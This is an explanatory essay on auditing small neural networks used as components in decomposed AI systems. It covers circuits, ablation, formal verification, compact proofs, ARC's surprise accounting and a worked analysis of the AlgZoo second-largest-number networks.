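# Small specialized or distilled models as fully auditable parts of a larger AI system

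## What a leaf is, and the case for making it small

A decomposed AI system splits a large job into small steps joined by code or text that people can read. Ordinary code carries out some of the steps, and neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training rather than written instructions, carry out the others. A leaf is a step at the bottom of the system that consists of one call to a neural network. Anyone can look up a leaf's input and output, but almost nobody can say why the input led to the output. One proposed remedy is to make each leaf small enough for people to understand fully and leave the rest of the work to the readable code.

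### Networks and parameters

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Its input, such as text, images or prices, is represented as numbers. The network multiplies these by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and repeats these steps until it produces an output. Training sets the parameters by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers therefore choose the training procedure, and the network's behaviour results from it. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions of parameters, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

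Size is only part of the trouble. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, includes one that takes in ten numbers, one after another, and gives the position of the second-largest. The network keeps a memory h of 16 numbers, all zero at the start. For each new input x it computes

h(new) = ReLU(A · h(old) + b · x)

where ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. After the tenth input it computes ten scores, C · h, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The column b holds 16 parameters, the square table A holds 16 × 16 = 256, and C holds 10 × 16 = 160. That makes 432 numbers, and the description leaves nothing out. The whole network fits on a printed page. A person can stare at that page for a long time without seeing why the network is usually right, or on which lists it goes wrong.

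Researchers who try to explain a network usually start with a piece of it. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020) introduced the approach, claiming that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying how its neurons connect. Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or fixing it at its average value, and seeing what changes. OpenAI found a circuit that closes quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit still did this when researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

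### Readable steps, opaque leaves

In *Factored Cognition*, Ought, a nonprofit that built an AI research assistant, names the general idea of breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a worked-out system of this sort, a language for writing plans in which each step receives only the inputs the plan lists for it. Some steps call a language model, while the rest only select, group or repeat data and give the same result every time. Every step has an address such as 1.3.2, and the software stores all of its inputs and outputs.

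When a NormCode plan goes wrong, the log shows which step failed and what input it had received. The steps that move data do not fail unexpectedly, so the search for the fault ends at a call to a model, and the log does not record what happened inside that call. Guan and colleagues tested the system on adding numbers of up to 150 digits in various bases, and it got every sum right. This is weak evidence about leaves, though, because the plan worked by generating ordinary Python code and running it.

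Asking the model to write out its reasoning helps an auditor little. As *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) points out, someone who audits this intermediate text can reject an undesired answer but cannot trace it to the computation responsible. The leaves of present systems also tend to be far more capable than their tasks require. NormCode's debugging app lets a user assign GPT-4o or Claude 3 to a step, so a network that can write essays and software may be used to answer one yes-or-no question about one sentence. All of that extra ability is in the one part of the system that nobody can inspect.

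### Two example leaves

The first example is a leaf that reads a list of bids and returns the position of the second-highest. An auction house needs this for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Given bids of 40, 55, 31 and 52, the bids leaf should answer "4", and the second bidder wins and pays 52. A short program can do this exactly by going through the list once and keeping track of where the two largest bids so far are. ARC's 432-parameter network is a bids leaf for ten bidders. There is no good reason to use a network when the program is available, but the leaf is a good test case because every list without ties has exactly one right answer.

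The other leaf classifies sentences from maintenance reports by whether they report a fault. A program that looks for words like "leak" and "broken" would wrongly flag "Checked for leaks, none found" and miss "Pump 4 is doing it again". Technicians would disagree about "belt has maybe a month left". The task therefore has no exact short program, and arguably no exact right answer either, which is why someone would want a network for it. Very small networks for related tasks are already on the market. Texas Instruments' *Model Zoo Reference* lists general-purpose classifiers with about 500 to 55,000 parameters and recommends them for tasks such as detecting motor faults. However, those classifiers work on signals from machines, not written sentences.

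How well a leaf works depends on its task distribution, which is the range of inputs it is expected to receive and how often each occurs. ARC's network gives the right position 95.3% of the time on lists whose numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero. Real bids are never negative, cluster at round figures and sometimes tie, so the network's accuracy on them may differ. It follows from the network's formulas that multiplying every bid by 100 multiplies every number in the calculation by 100 and leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it makes no difference whether the bids are in euros or cents. Adding a fixed fee of 10 to every bid may change the network's answer, even though the correct answer stays the same. For the maintenance leaf, the task distribution is whatever the technicians at a particular plant write, which includes thousands of routine entries, a few misspelt ones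 and an occasional sentence about a new machine.

### Where the idea comes from

*Cognitive Emulation*, a February 2023 proposal from the London AI safety startup Conjecture, asks builders to stop gaining new abilities by enlarging black boxes and instead to compose systems out of simpler parts that solve problems the way people do. It uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. It concedes that some Magic will be necessary, but asks builders to keep the amount to a minimum and track where they use it and why. It compares this to the programming language Rust, which by default protects programmers from a class of memory errors and makes them mark any code without that protection with the keyword "unsafe", so that reviewers know where to look. The leaves of a decomposed system correspond to the code marked "unsafe".

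The company held back most technical details because it thought other developers were racing toward powerful AI, so the text describes aims more than a design. Conjecture's follow-up that July, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), is closer to the idea of small leaves. It proposes laying out human reasoning explicitly, using language models sparingly, and building the most specific module or model that can solve each task. Neither text requires a full account of every parameter in every module, which would be necessary if the advice to minimize Magic were taken to mean reducing it to zero.

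Conjecture claimed no credit for the underlying ideas and named Ought among its predecessors. In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguished two ways of building an AI system. Developers can train the whole system on its final results, or they can break the task into steps that make sense to people and supervise each step. Ought's example is a person who wonders whether to take iron supplements. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomized trial on a similar population, throws out the bad ones and summarizes the rest. People can judge this procedure without waiting years to learn whether the advice was good. Ought also expected that limiting the black-box computation in each component would make it easier to know what the component does, and it saw this as complementary to research on how networks work internally. The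 case for small leaves combines the two approaches by proposing that developers divide the work until each network is small and then study how each network works internally.

Preferring narrow models does not require looking inside them. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) advocate systems that pass each query to a suitable specialist model. They argue that specialists are easier to test and repair because they handle a narrower range of inputs. Their specialists remain black boxes, and other models judge them by their answers.

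### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case for small auditable leaves is as follows.

1. The work divides into narrow tasks.
2. A tiny model can do each task well enough.
3. People can audit a tiny model completely.
4. The way the model is made adds no unwanted behaviour, or the audit finds it.
5. Audited leaves with readable connections give a checkable system.

Dividing the work requires cuts that give each leaf a describable range of inputs and little need for information about the rest of the system. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, measured the effect of a good cut in an editor for 3D scenes, where users type requests in plain language. When language models handled the whole request, one with 494 million parameters picked the right objects in 5% of 22 test cases, and the best of four commercial models did so in 68%. Gowda then had an ordinary program pick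 the objects by their labels wherever the request was unambiguous, and the score became 91% for eight of the nine models, both large and small. That score is due to the program, since the models no longer did that part of the job.

Gowda also gives conditions for such a cut to exist. Every object needs a fixed name, the system must be able to list all the objects, and each operation must either work or fail cleanly. A database meets these conditions, unlike a photograph. Somebody also has to supply the names. Naming an unlabelled part was the one task in the editor that could not be divided, and scores on its nine test cases still ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the two strongest. For the two example leaves, this method would give the bids to a program straight away and leave the maintenance sentence to a model.

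Someone has to set a threshold for whether a tiny model does its task "well enough", and that threshold depends on the consequences of mistakes. An auction house can accept almost no wrong prices. A maintenance office might tolerate many false alarms if the leaf almost never misses a fault. The model has to meet the threshold on its real task distribution, including the rare sentences, which may be the ones that matter. It also has to be small enough to audit. The smallest model in Gowda's comparison runs on modest hardware and counts as small for a language model, yet it has more than a million times as many parameters as ARC's bids network.

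A complete audit is an account of a network that explains all of its behaviour from its parameters. Finding one circuit is not enough, because a circuit accounts for one behaviour and the network may have others. For the bids leaf, an auditor could compare the account with the short program and list the cases where they differ. For the maintenance leaf, there is nothing to compare the account with, so the auditor would have to turn the leaf's parameters into a rule that people can state, and the people responsible for the plant would then have to decide whether to accept it. An audit must also require little enough work that auditors can do it for every leaf in the system and repeat it whenever someone retrains one.

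A builder may train the tiny model on labelled examples or use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Either method could introduce behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a labeller's habit of marking every sentence about one disliked machine as a fault. The premise about how the model is made holds if the builder can keep such behaviour out. It also holds if the audit is complete, because the unwanted behaviour must then appear somewhere in the account, and somebody only has to recognize it as unwanted. If the audit is partial, safety depends more on how the model is made. Leahy and Alfour (2024) took that approach in Conjecture's later plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They thought it hopeless to reverse-engineer everything in an already trained language model. They instead imagined an "empty"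 one that first learns only patterns and then receives facts one at a time, with a check after each, but they could not afford to build it.

Finally, true statements about individual leaves must together support a true statement about the system. For this, each leaf must receive the kind of inputs it was audited on, and the connecting code must be correct as well as readable. NormCode's compiler, for instance, verifies that a plan has a valid structure, but Guan and colleagues state that it cannot verify whether the plan achieves its purpose. Code can also become less readable as a system grows. Leahy and Alfour give the example of Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short reusable scripts. It wrote sensible scripts for crafting a chest and mining coal, but later accumulated odd ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

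The leaves must also stay unchanged after they are audited, and there will be pressure to change them. Ought warns that a team can almost always raise a system's overall score by training all the components together on the final result, and that the components then soon lose the separate meanings that made them readable. A leaf trained this way would need a new audit.

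## What a complete audit would have to show

An auditor may approve a leaf after running it on many examples, finding the part of it responsible for its behaviour, proving that it never breaks a certain rule, proving a minimum accuracy, or working out from its parameters why it is as accurate as it is. People call all of these checking or understanding a network, but they support different conclusions, and a leaf can pass most of them while part of its behaviour stays unexplained.

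### Testing on samples

The easiest check is to run the leaf on inputs drawn from the task distribution and count the failures. If the leaf fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and it falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An auditor who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the maintenance leaf, 3,000 correctly classified sentences bound the rate at one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million would take three million correctly classified sentences with trusted labels.

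The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. If the plant buys a new kind of machine and technicians start writing about it, the old result is weak evidence of how the leaf will handle the new sentences. Sampling also doesn't show why the leaf succeeds, so the auditor cannot work out which changes in the inputs would matter.

### Circuits and ablation

To explain a network's output, researchers usually look for a circuit, ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the full network's output. This comparison is meant to measure faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds three measures: whether the circuit can do the task alone, whether the rest of the network fails without it, and how small a share of the connections it uses.

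Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers switch off the parts of the model outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a circuit in the early language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. A researcher can replace the numbers outside the circuit with zeros, with their averages over many sentences, or with numbers from a run on a similar sentence about other people. Averages remove only what varies between the sentences, so anything common to all of them, such as general grammar, stays switched on. The researcher must also choose whether to alter whole units or single connections, and at which words. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Small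 changes in these choices often altered the score a great deal, so the score partly measures the researcher's method.

A circuit can also pass perfectly and still be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task without error. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. That gives about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

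Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it helps an auditor only on inputs where somebody has compared the explanation with the network, because rival circuits that match on those inputs may differ on others. A complete audit would derive every output from all of the parameters. Having several correct versions of it would do no harm, because they could not disagree about any output.

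An explanation of a network may leave part of the network unexplained. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that adds numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. They found that the network represents the numbers as waves and combines the waves using rules from trigonometry. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this analysis did not explain how the layer of ReLU units produces the combined waves. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) evaluates the same analysis against a set of axioms, and for one stage it treats two internal states as equivalent if they have identical effects later in the calculation. This criterion is suited to checking what the stage passes on, but it leaves open how the stage computes it.

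### Proof without explanation

Ablation tests usually cover only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in image classifiers in the usual way, then checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full network under every small change to the images, including changes nobody had sampled. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the image dataset. When they required a proof at each step of the search, all of the circuits did, and these were not much larger. The search took three to fifty minutes per circuit with proofs, compared with less than a second with sampling.

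The proofs came from formal verification. A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of a bad output, and determines whether any allowed input leads to that output, even if there are infinitely many allowed inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, where a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winning tool calculates upper and lower limits for the numbers in each layer and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose to settle it.

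A proof of this kind can be a very long list of cases, and reading it would not tell anyone why the network behaves well. It also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Writing the property is easy for the bids leaf, but nobody can write "reports a fault" as a condition on numbers, so a verifier could check only side conditions on the maintenance leaf, such as whether its answer stays the same when "Pump 4" becomes "Pump 5". Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while computers round, so an input very close to the boundary may come out differently when the network runs.

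### Shorter proofs and more understanding

Some proofs do depend on an explanation, and their length gives a rough measure of how good it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) founded this line of work with *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes in k whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, k was 4. They trained the network from 151 random starting points, and the results averaged 99.92% accuracy. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which proves the exact accuracy, but this proof is long and treats the network as a black box.

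Gross and colleagues then examined one of the networks in detail and confirmed that the others work the same way. The network gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use these facts in different amounts and combinations. Each is a program that takes in the network's parameters and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach.

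One strategy uses the fact that the network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers. The program then has to check on the order of 64³ cases, compared with 64⁴ for brute force. Brute force took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The simpler-list strategy took about 2²⁵, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. A strategy that used the whole explanation took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed 70.2%. Shorter proofs relied less on checking the network case by case. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

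Small errors without any pattern weaken the guarantees. For example, the explanation treats one table of numbers in the network as a single strong pattern, which is nearly correct, but what remains looks like noise. A proof has to assume that this noise does the most damage possible, which Gross and colleagues compare to an ablation with the worst possible values. When they simplified three tables separately and combined the worst cases, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors don't add up, in which case better explanations would not remove the problem.

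In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of such networks. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these into a proof, it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100, in about a third of the time brute force took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of those worked differently from the explanation.

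They also took a network that an earlier team's explanation could not fit and repeated that team's interventions on it, changing numbers inside the network and watching the output. The results again supported that explanation. An explanation can thus pass such tests and still be wrong, whereas a tight proof is strong evidence that it is right. A weak proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since someone might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof.

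### Estimates and surprise

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but does not expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must rule out every unlucky interaction between the parts of a network, and that proving the absence of a pattern is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect otherwise. ARC proposes assuming that the only patterns are those somebody has pointed out, and revising the conclusion if another turns up.

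The result is a mechanistic estimate, a figure for a network's behaviour deduced from its parameters rather than from running examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. Suppose it outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would then give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would change its estimate only for those hundred inputs and keep an average of 0 for all other inputs, because nothing in the known structure connects those hundred with the rest.

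Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, mechanistically estimated the average probability that a transformer for finding the largest of ten numbers assigns to the right answer. The estimate was 0.99992, and the actual average was 0.99990. When he added random noise to the network's parameters, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. The estimates are much closer to the true values than the guarantees from compact proofs are, but they provide no guarantee themselves.

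An estimate can also be close by luck, or because somebody checked an enormous number of cases. ARC therefore judges explanations by surprise accounting, which counts in bits what an explanation has to check and what it leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on the side named in advance. ARC gives the example of a network of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could have gone either way, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit for the explanation but lowers the total to about 107. The bottom half of the network is also the exact negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. Noticing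 this means checking 15 pairs of connections and 7 pairs of gates, which brings the total down to 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits, with nothing left to explain.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into it. That number is roughly how many times training had to halve the range of possible networks to reach one this good. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The count depends on what the explainer treats as the default. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if it could equally have been an AND, and ARC has no general rule for choosing such defaults.

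### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC explains in this way is a bids leaf for two bidders. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network should give the position of the smaller number. It works in the same way as the 432-parameter network, but its memory h holds only two numbers. In ARC's notation, the tables called b, A and C earlier are W_hi, W_hh and W_oh, with 2, 4 and 4 parameters, and the final scores are called logits:

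h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

logits = W_oh h

In the first formula, the h on the right is the old memory. ARC found that it could also build a version by hand that never errs:

- W_hi = (1, −1)
- W_hh has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
- W_oh has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

This is how it handles the same two bids in either order:

| Step | Inputs (3, 5) | Inputs (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after the first input | ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0) | ReLU(5, −5) = (5, 0) |
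| Multiply by W_hh | (−3, 3) | (−5, 5) |
| Add W_hi times the second input | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Apply ReLU | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Logits | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Answer | first position, which holds 3 | second position, which holds 3 |

For inputs x and then y, the hand-built network's logits are always y − x and x − y, and this formula fully describes its behavior. The first position has the higher logit exactly when x is smaller than y.

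Training produced less tidy numbers. An auditor can simplify them somewhat by multiplying everything that enters a neuron by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number, which changes no output. After this rescaling, W_hi is exactly (1, −1), and all the other parameters have the same signs as in the hand-built version. The two negative entries of W_hh lie between −1 and 0, and the two positive ones are at least 1.

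Let Δ be the second logit minus the first, so that the network picks the first position when Δ is negative. Each ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero. For each pattern of passed and zeroed inputs, Δ = px − qy, where p and q are positive constants. The patterns divide the (x, y) plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and there Δ always has the right sign. For example, if x is positive and y is much larger, p is no greater than q, so px − qy is negative and the network correctly picks the first position.

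The other two wedges contain the line x = y, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. There the network is right on every pair only if p and q are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line that is slightly off the true one, with a slope that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half as much, measured in radians, so each of the two wedges contains a sliver of wrong answers about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together the slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is 2π. Inputs from a bell curve centred on zero are spread evenly in all directions, so the error rate is

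1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

ARC measured almost the same rate by running the network. A set of ten thousand random trials would have found no error about 46% of the time.

Besides giving an error rate, the explanation shows that the network can go wrong only when both numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about one part in 2,000. The network would therefore never make a mistake for an auction house that requires bids to differ by at least 1%, but it might for one that accepts bids of 10,000 and 10,001. An auditor can work this out without running new tests, even though the distribution of real bids looks nothing like a bell curve.

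ARC then adds up the surprise. It checked the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of the four entries of W_hh was larger or smaller than 1 in size, which gives 14 yes-or-no results, or 14 bits. Checking which of p and q was larger in the four outer wedges added 4 bits. The match between p and q to one part in 2¹¹ added 11 bits in each of the two middle wedges, or 22 bits. The rescaling added none, since it works for any network of this design. The total is 14 + 4 + 22, or about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the estimate is practically exact. The total is rough, since the sizes of the entries of W_hh already determine which of p and q is larger in the outer wedges, and one could argue for 36.

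ARC counts this as full understanding because training plausibly also used about 40 bits of optimization. Training probably had to bring p and q close together, because they would be unlikely to match so well by chance. The estimate for training rests on this argument, and nobody measured the number of bits directly.

### Why the method does not carry over to deeper networks

The explanation of the ten-parameter network goes through the wedges almost one at a time, which is easy with six. Each further step of a calculation can split every existing region again, so the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. This design uses the same table W_hh for every input, so a longer list adds many regions but only a few parameters. If checking each region takes even one bit, the total soon exceeds the number of bits needed to store all the parameters, which is the most optimization that training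 can have put into the network. By ARC's measure, such an explanation would be worse than a printout of the parameters, and it would take far more computation than random testing.

ARC now concentrates on a goal that it considers easier than full understanding. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For every type of network, there should be a method that deduces the average output from the parameters and some advice about the network's structure. The method should need no more computing time than sampling and have no larger squared error, and the advice should be at most about as long as the network itself. ARC noticed that the advice could contain the answer, so the final version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. Short advice could not contain a separate answer to each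 possible question.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mechanistic method beats sampling on very wide networks with random parameters. The method calculates how averages, correlations and more complicated statistics change from layer to layer, without running examples. In random networks with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The paper lists trained, narrow and very deep networks as open problems. An auditable leaf would be both trained and narrow, so the result does not yet apply to it.

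### The standard for "complete"

ARC's test of full understanding is the best starting point, but a complete audit of a leaf has to meet two further conditions. One is that it must account for the output on every input the leaf can receive, and any remaining error must follow from the parameters, as the slivers of wrong answers do in the ten-parameter network. ARC's test applies to a single figure, usually the accuracy. A maintenance leaf with a hidden rule that affects one sentence in a billion has almost the same accuracy as one without it, so an explanation of the accuracy could leave the rule out.

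The other condition is that people can read the account. ARC does not require this, and expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. That might be acceptable if another program uses the explanation, but the case for small leaves depends on people understanding them. The account need not be elegant. If a leaf has memorized forty unusual phrases, a list of them is a fair account of that part, provided no shorter account exists.

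An engineer could object that this is far stricter than anyone needs. People rely on plenty of components without knowing why they work, as long as they fail rarely enough. For most leaves the objection is right, and a weaker standard will do:

- **Samples** are enough for the maintenance leaf if a false alarm costs a technician ten minutes and a missed fault costs little more. Somebody has to repeat the test when the plant changes.
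- **Formal verification** suits a rule that must never fail, such as that two bids at least 1% apart never come out in the wrong order.
- **A compact proof** suits a buyer who wants a guaranteed minimum accuracy over more inputs than a computer can try.
- **A circuit tested by ablation** can help someone repair a leaf that marks every sentence about one disliked machine as a fault. If changing the circuit removes the habit, it does not matter that another circuit might have served as well.
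- **A mechanistic estimate** is useful when failures are too rare to show up in samples, even if the explanation behind it is too long to count as full understanding.

These standards all work best when the auditor already knows what to look for. A verifier checks only the properties that somebody wrote down, and a proof of 95% accuracy does not show what the model does in the other 5% of cases. Only a complete audit can reliably find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

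## How large a network has been fully understood

Among networks trained without any effort to make them readable, the largest that anyone has come close to auditing completely has 32 parameters. It belongs to AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC released in January 2026 as test cases for full explanations. The networks fall into four families, with one task each. Large language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC considers understanding the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

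ARC's researchers have spent by far the most time on networks that find the second-largest number in a list, a family that includes the bids leaf. They fully understand the ten-parameter network for two bids and more or less understand the 32-parameter network for three. They have also put substantial effort into the 432-parameter network for ten bids but have not yet managed to understand it.

### Three bids and 32 parameters

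The network for three bids has the same design as the one for two, but its memory holds four numbers. It gives the right position for 98.5% of lists drawn from a bell curve. Going through each region of inputs separately would already take too many checks to count as an explanation, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries, which are parts of the calculation so alike that one check can cover several of them.

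This led to two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computing. To rule out a lucky match, ARC added random noise to the parameters many times and compared each altered network's estimated accuracy with its actual accuracy. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks the explanation also more or less passes surprise accounting, its test of full understanding, but is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter network.

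As with two bids, the analysis let people build a better network by hand. The hand-built network for three bids is right 99.99% of the time and makes about 150 times fewer mistakes than the trained one.

### Ten bids and 432 parameters

With ten bids there are far too many regions to check, even with the help of symmetries. ARC instead looked for features, meaning quantities that people can name and that the network keeps in its memory. The memory has 16 neurons, numbered from 0 to 15. After rescaling them, ARC noticed that neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other 14. Rounded to whole numbers, their parameters give these rules, where x is the new bid and the neurons on the right have their old values:

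neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The two neurons always add up to the highest bid so far, or to zero if no bid has been positive. When a new bid arrives, neuron 2 takes over the old maximum and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new bid beats it, if it does. Three more neurons build on this pair:

neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

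neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x)

Neuron 7 holds how far the new bid falls short of the highest bid so far. Neuron 6 holds the same shortfall with the previous bid left out, because the old value of neuron 2 does not yet include that bid. Neuron 1 leaves out the bid before the previous one. ARC calls such quantities leave-one-out maximums. With the rounded rules, the bids 40, 55, 31 and 52 produce these values:

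| New bid | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 (nothing left out) | Neuron 6 (previous bid left out) | Neuron 1 (bid before that left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 55 | 0 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| 52 | 55 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

After the fourth bid, neuron 7 is 3 because 52 is 3 short of the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out 31, which makes no difference, so it is also 3. Neuron 1 leaves out 55 and is 0, so 55 was the highest bid and 52 is the highest of the rest. Someone who knows the rules can read the answer for these four bids from the memory.

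ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that keeps all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons and has 726 parameters (22 + 484 + 220), while the trained network has 432 by the same count. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot contain a full copy of this design.

### What the account leaves out

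The rules above cover five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in the hand-built one. The rules are also approximations because the true parameters differ slightly from whole numbers, and the resulting errors matter more in neurons that build on several others.

ARC calls the account incomplete mainly because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Sampling is hard to match here because the network takes so little computation to run. One list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand lists take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The resulting estimate is typically within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this trade-off between computation and error by reasoning from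 the parameters. It would consider success on most of its larger networks a major breakthrough.

The comparison with sampling matters even for a network this easy to test, because some behaviour is too rare to test for. ARC gives the example of an output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. Estimating its probability by running the whole network would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all. An auditor who cannot derive even a network's accuracy from its parameters probably cannot derive the probability of a rare failure.

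### Outside attempts

In February 2026 two readers posted partial explanations of the 432-parameter network in the comments on ARC's announcement. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Each receives an input from the memory that is close to a weighted sum of the highest and second-highest bids so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the highest bid arrived. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader could only partly explain how the parameters produce this pattern and did not know how the network tracks the second-highest bid's position.

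When the other reader set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers, which should not matter. Switching off almost any neuron lowered the accuracy sharply, so no large part of the network is idle.

This reader then described how the network stores a position. After a large bid arrives, the 16 numbers in memory move along a spiral, one step for each further bid, and the final table of parameters converts the angle reached into a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the highest bid comes first from lists where the second-highest does. ARC replied that the reader seemed to be getting close, and asked the reader to turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations from the parameters, whereas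 the reader had only observed them while running the network.

The reader then found that, once a large bid has arrived, the set of neurons that ReLU zeroes at each step is fairly predictable. With that set fixed, the remaining steps reduce to multiplication by a single table, which is much easier to analyse. This is progress, but the reader was unsure whether it met ARC's request and did not estimate the accuracy. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the challenge.

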